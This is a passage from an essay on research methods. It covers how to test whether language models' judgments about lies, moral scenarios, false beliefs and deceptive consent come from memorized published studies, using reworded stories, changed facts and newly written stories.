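If a model produces written reasoning, the researcher can also search it for references to research. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found remarks such as "this is a classic example of a false belief test". A lack of such remarks is only weak evidence against memorization, because written reasoning doesn't always include what influenced the answer.

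An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests how a recalled result can mislead a model. In the story it used, Alice leaves her violin in a blue container, and while she is out, her sister moves it to a red one. The researchers asked models to predict how people would divide 100% among four containers when judging where Alice would look. People gave the blue container 59% to 71%, depending on the version of the story, while GPT-5 predicted 80% to 85%. Between 46% and 62% of GPT-5's reasoning texts mentioned research findings, such as studies in which 80% to 90% of people chose the original container. But those studies typically used two containers, so GPT-5 was probably applying a real result to an experiment with a different design.

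Because the prompt was about other people's answers, GPT-5 may have drawn on published findings. Coleman and Kay's second question is also about other people's answers, since it asks how sure the reader is that others would agree. Researchers who use their scoring method should therefore check whether the model's verdicts show the same pattern when that question is left out.

### One story through three tests

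The remaining tests change the story. A researcher would start from the published wording, but here is a short paraphrase of the story in which Jacob accidentally tells the truth: "Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house. He tells the agents she is at the grocery store. She is in fact at the grocery store."

| Version | What the researcher writes | Verdict from the facts | Verdict recalled from the published case |
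|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "Two officers want to know where Jacob's friend Mary has gone. As far as he knows, she's visiting her brother, but he says she's out buying food. That turns out to be true." | Same as for the original | Same, if the model recognizes the case |
| One fact changed | The original, except that "Jacob thinks she is at the grocery store" | He told the truth | He lied |
| New story | "A buyer asks Omar how old his guitar strings are. Omar thinks they are years old. He tells her they are new. They are in fact new, because his sister replaced them yesterday." | Needs new human ratings | None available |

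Another test is to reword the story without changing the facts. If the model's rating stays the same, the rating doesn't depend on the exact words, but it may still depend on a memorized plot. If the rating changes, the original wording may have matched memorized text that the new wording didn't, or the model's ratings may be unstable. Rewording Omar's story in the same way helps to separate these explanations, because an unstable model should also change its rating of Omar.

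*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave six models the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and an equivalent version set in the sky. The share of answers in favour of acting rose from 2.8% to 100% for Aya-23 and from 16.2% to 84.3% for Zephyr, but barely changed for GPT-4o mini (98.8% to 100%). Most of the models were small, and several also answered inconsistently when the wording was closer to the original, so their changes are more likely to reflect instability than memory. GPT-4o mini's consistency doesn't rule out memory, because it could have recognized such a famous problem in either version.

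Another way to test for memorization is to change one decisive fact. Replacing "her brother's house" with "the grocery store" turns Jacob's accidental truth into a plain truth, although nearly every word is the same. If the model's answer is now that Jacob told the truth, it isn't just repeating the verdict on the published case, but it could still be applying a rule it learned from a textbook.

If the model still labels Jacob's statement a lie, the researcher should make the same change to Omar's story, so that Omar thinks the strings are new. A model that gets Omar's story right but Jacob's wrong is probably recalling Jacob's case. If it gets both wrong, it may have trouble tracking what people believe, which a separate question about what Jacob thinks can confirm. The answers to a single pair of stories could differ by chance, so the comparison needs several published stories, each paired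 with a new one.

Each new story needs its own human ratings, because people judged even Jacob's and Karen's accidental truths differently. The human figure for Jacob can't serve as the standard for Omar, so new readers have to rate Omar's story with the same question and answer options as the model. If the model agrees with people about as well on the new stories as on the old ones, recall of published results is no longer a good explanation for its agreement.

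A drop in agreement on new stories is harder to interpret. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that models do surprisingly better on tasks whose data came out before their training text was collected. But the new stories may be less clear or include more borderline cases. The old and new sets should therefore have the same mix of ordinary lies, accidental truths and misleading statements. The researcher should compare the model's agreement on each set with that set's human ceiling, and should finish collecting the human ratings and running the model before anyone publishes the new stories.

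### Moral scenarios with a changed fact

The largest relevant test of changed facts comes from Schröder and colleagues, who argue that language models do not simulate human psychology. In their wider study, they took 30 of the 464 moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had matched people's ratings and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, to change its meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him".

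The researchers recruited 400 Americans online and analysed the answers of 374, who rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models each rated the same scenarios ten times. One model, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human answers from 160 experiments. The last two columns of the table compare each rater's answers to the original and reworded scenarios.

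| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between original and reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

People's average rating for the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. In another scenario, someone takes a shortcut to win a marathon. When this was changed so that the runner stayed on the course, people's average rose from −2.51 to 1.22, but GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly, from −3.80 to −3.90. People's published averages changed sign in eight of the 30 scenarios, sometimes only barely, while GPT-4o-mini's did not change sign in any.

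The scenario closest to lying is about a false rumour. People were much less critical when the rumour was that a colleague used to be a teacher (−1.85) than when it was that the colleague used to be a sex worker (−3.14). GPT-4o-mini's rating changed by less than half as much.

Schröder and colleagues attribute these results to how models learn. They argue that training on text gives a reason to expect sensible answers to similar strings of words, but not to situations with similar meanings. The results for the two GPT models fit this account well. The results for Llama and CENTAUR fit it less well, because these models changed their ratings more than half as much as people did. After correction for multiple comparisons, the correlation between each model's ratings of the original and reworded versions also didn't differ reliably from the human correlation.

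The study can't show whether the models recalled the original scenarios or relied on emotive words such as "kill", because it includes no new scenarios with the same facts. The models may also have treated some of the new words as typing errors, although they were told that surprising words were not mistakes. Some of the reworded scenarios were also bizarre, such as closing a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in. People's average ratings for the reworded scenarios were closer together, which lowers any correlation with them but doesn't explain why the models' ratings changed so little.

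The study is good evidence that a model's ratings can correlate at 0.99 with human ratings on published scenarios even when the model fails to account for changed facts. It is weaker evidence for the general claim that models can't simulate human psychology, since it covers four older models and one kind of judgment. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against human answers in every new application, which is sound advice even for someone who rejects that claim.

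### Altered false-belief stories since 2023

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) popularized this method of testing models with small changes. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Michal Kosinski had argued that this ability might have emerged in language models, because GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard tests of false belief.

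In one test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box, so John should still think the cat is in the basket. Ullman altered both stories so that the usual answer became wrong.

The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer about what Sam or John believed. The last column comes from de Haan and colleagues, who wrote two new stories for each type of change and gave them to Claude, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini, all with reasoning. The column averages the four models' published scores, where 100% means every answer and explanation was correct.

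| Change to the story | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong answer | Reasoning models: average score |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 81% |
| A friend she trusts has told her what is inside | 97% | 94% |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% | 88% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 13% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
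| Mark tells John he will move the cat | 97% | 100% |

The newer models handled most of the changes but failed almost completely on two. In one of the new stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is away. In its reasoning, Claude described this as "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although he could presumably see the flower when he came in. Recalling the answer to the standard test would produce this error.

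De Haan and colleagues prefer the explanation that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, reached a related conclusion by changing a transparent-container story one step at a time. Models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. In Ullman's bag story, the narrator states that the contents are visible, but in his cat story the reader has to infer it. If the new stories kept that difference, it would help explain why models now pass one and fail the other.

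Lying vignettes should therefore state the changed fact outright. A model that fails when Jacob's belief is only implied may have missed the inference, but if it fails when the narrator states the belief, recall becomes a better explanation. Missing an inference can't explain all of GPT-3.5's errors, because the model also gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was still in the basket.

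In these studies, a formatting error and a follow-up question each changed a model's answer, and both could also affect lie ratings. Ullman had to correct an early version of his paper because an accidental double space had changed GPT-3.5's answer to one prompt. Claude, running without reasoning, first answered that a man who had put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe it contained shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. A researcher should therefore record the first lie rating and treat any answer after a follow-up question as a separate result.

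De Haan and colleagues wrote their own stories because Ullman's altered versions had been published and might already have been in the training text. The original tests have the same problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4 had probably seen many of the false-belief tests it passed.

### Consent obtained by lies

*The Generative Reasonable Person* offers evidence that models pick up more than textbook rules. It uses a story from an experiment by the law professor Roseanna Sommers, in which a shop clerk lies to a customer either about a product or about reward points. The customer plans to give the product to charity and is buying it mainly to earn points for a trip.

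Sommers's readers thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet also thought the customer had consented more in that version. Legal doctrine implies less consent, because it treats a lie about something important to the buyer as a reason to deny consent. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, with the eight models' answers combined.

| Rating | Lie about | People | Models |
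|---|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered | Points | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| How much the lie mattered | The product | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| How far the customer consented | Points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| How far the customer consented | The product | 3.68 | 2.08 |

Seven of the eight models, which included GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave higher consent ratings for the lie about points. Seven also rated that lie as mattering more, but they may not be the same seven, so the counts don't show that seven models reproduced both halves of the human pattern. Arbel calculates that seven out of eight would occur by chance only 3.5% of the time, but this treats the models as independent. They probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be.

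Arbel argues that a model reciting legal doctrine would have given the opposite answers on consent. This is a good argument against recall of doctrine, but it doesn't rule out recall of Sommers's experiment, which she published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2020, years before the release of the models he tested. Her article reports the conflict with doctrine, so a model that had learned her result could reproduce that conflict.

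Arbel recognizes that models may have been trained on the studies he repeats, so he collects each answer in a new session and compares the difference between the two versions instead of the ratings themselves. New sessions stop a model from adjusting one answer to fit another, but they all use the same trained model, so a finding it has memorized is available in every session. Comparing differences doesn't help when the published finding is itself a difference. Arbel argues that a model can't predict the change an experimenter makes, but in this case the change had been in print for years.

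The sizes of the effects give some evidence against memorization. The models' consent ratings were about half of people's, and the difference between the two versions was 0.35 points for the models and 1.04 for people. A model that had memorized Sommers's averages should have come closer. It could still have memorized which version received the higher rating without memorizing the averages.

A better test would keep the conflict with doctrine and change everything else. Suppose a woman buys a painting only because the gallery promises free parking for a year, and she plans to give the painting away. In one version the gallery lies about the parking, and in the other it lies about whether the picture is a painting or a print. If new readers again see more consent after the lie about parking, which matters more to her, and the models agree with them, that agreement is unlikely to come from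 recalling Sommers's experiment.

GPT-4's ratings of misleading statements conflict with the traditional philosophical rule that such statements are not lies. But several experiments in which people called them lies were published before GPT-4 was released. Ratings of new misleading statements would show whether GPT-4 had learned how people use the word "lie" or only what those experiments found.

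### What would count as understanding

Researchers disagree about whether a model that passed every test would understand what a lie is. Such a model's ratings would follow changes in belief, aim and fact, and would agree with new readers' ratings of new stories.

Following Alan Turing, De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. On this view, responding correctly to changed facts is enough to count as having the skill. Ullman's objection to GPT-3.5 still holds on this view, because the model's lack of understanding showed in its answers. He compares it to a machine that correctly answers a hundred easy multiplication problems and then fails completely on 213 × 261. The failure matters more than the 99% success rate because someone who had learned to multiply could solve the harder problem too.

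But Ullman doesn't think that passing would settle the question. Kosinski had said we must either accept that models which pass the tests have a theory of mind or reject the tests as measures of it in people. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for children and not for models, because we also consider how an answer was produced. Children receive far less language than models do, and we have reason to think their minds work differently. His example is a detector that plays a recorded "have a nice day" when someone walks past. A friendly person might say the same words, but we are entitled to ignore them once we know they come from a recording.

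A defender of the behavioural view can reply that the recording would fail a test with changed facts, since it would wish people a nice day even during a fire. Ullman's harder case is a model trained on so many examples that almost any new story resembles one it has seen. Such a model could pass every test researchers think of without reasoning about beliefs. The two views then differ on whether such a model would still lack something, and testing it on more vignettes can't resolve that.

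Evidence about how the model reaches its answers could help. Researchers would need to find out whether the model internally represents Jacob's belief separately from Mary's location, and whether altering that representation changes the verdict. Such evidence would still not satisfy someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience, a question de Haan and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

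Someone who only wants to predict how a model will classify statements doesn't need to take a side, because success on changed and new stories is enough, within the range of stories tested. Claiming that the model has the same concept of lying as people requires an argument about what having a concept involves, because on Ullman's view even perfect agreement would not settle the claim.
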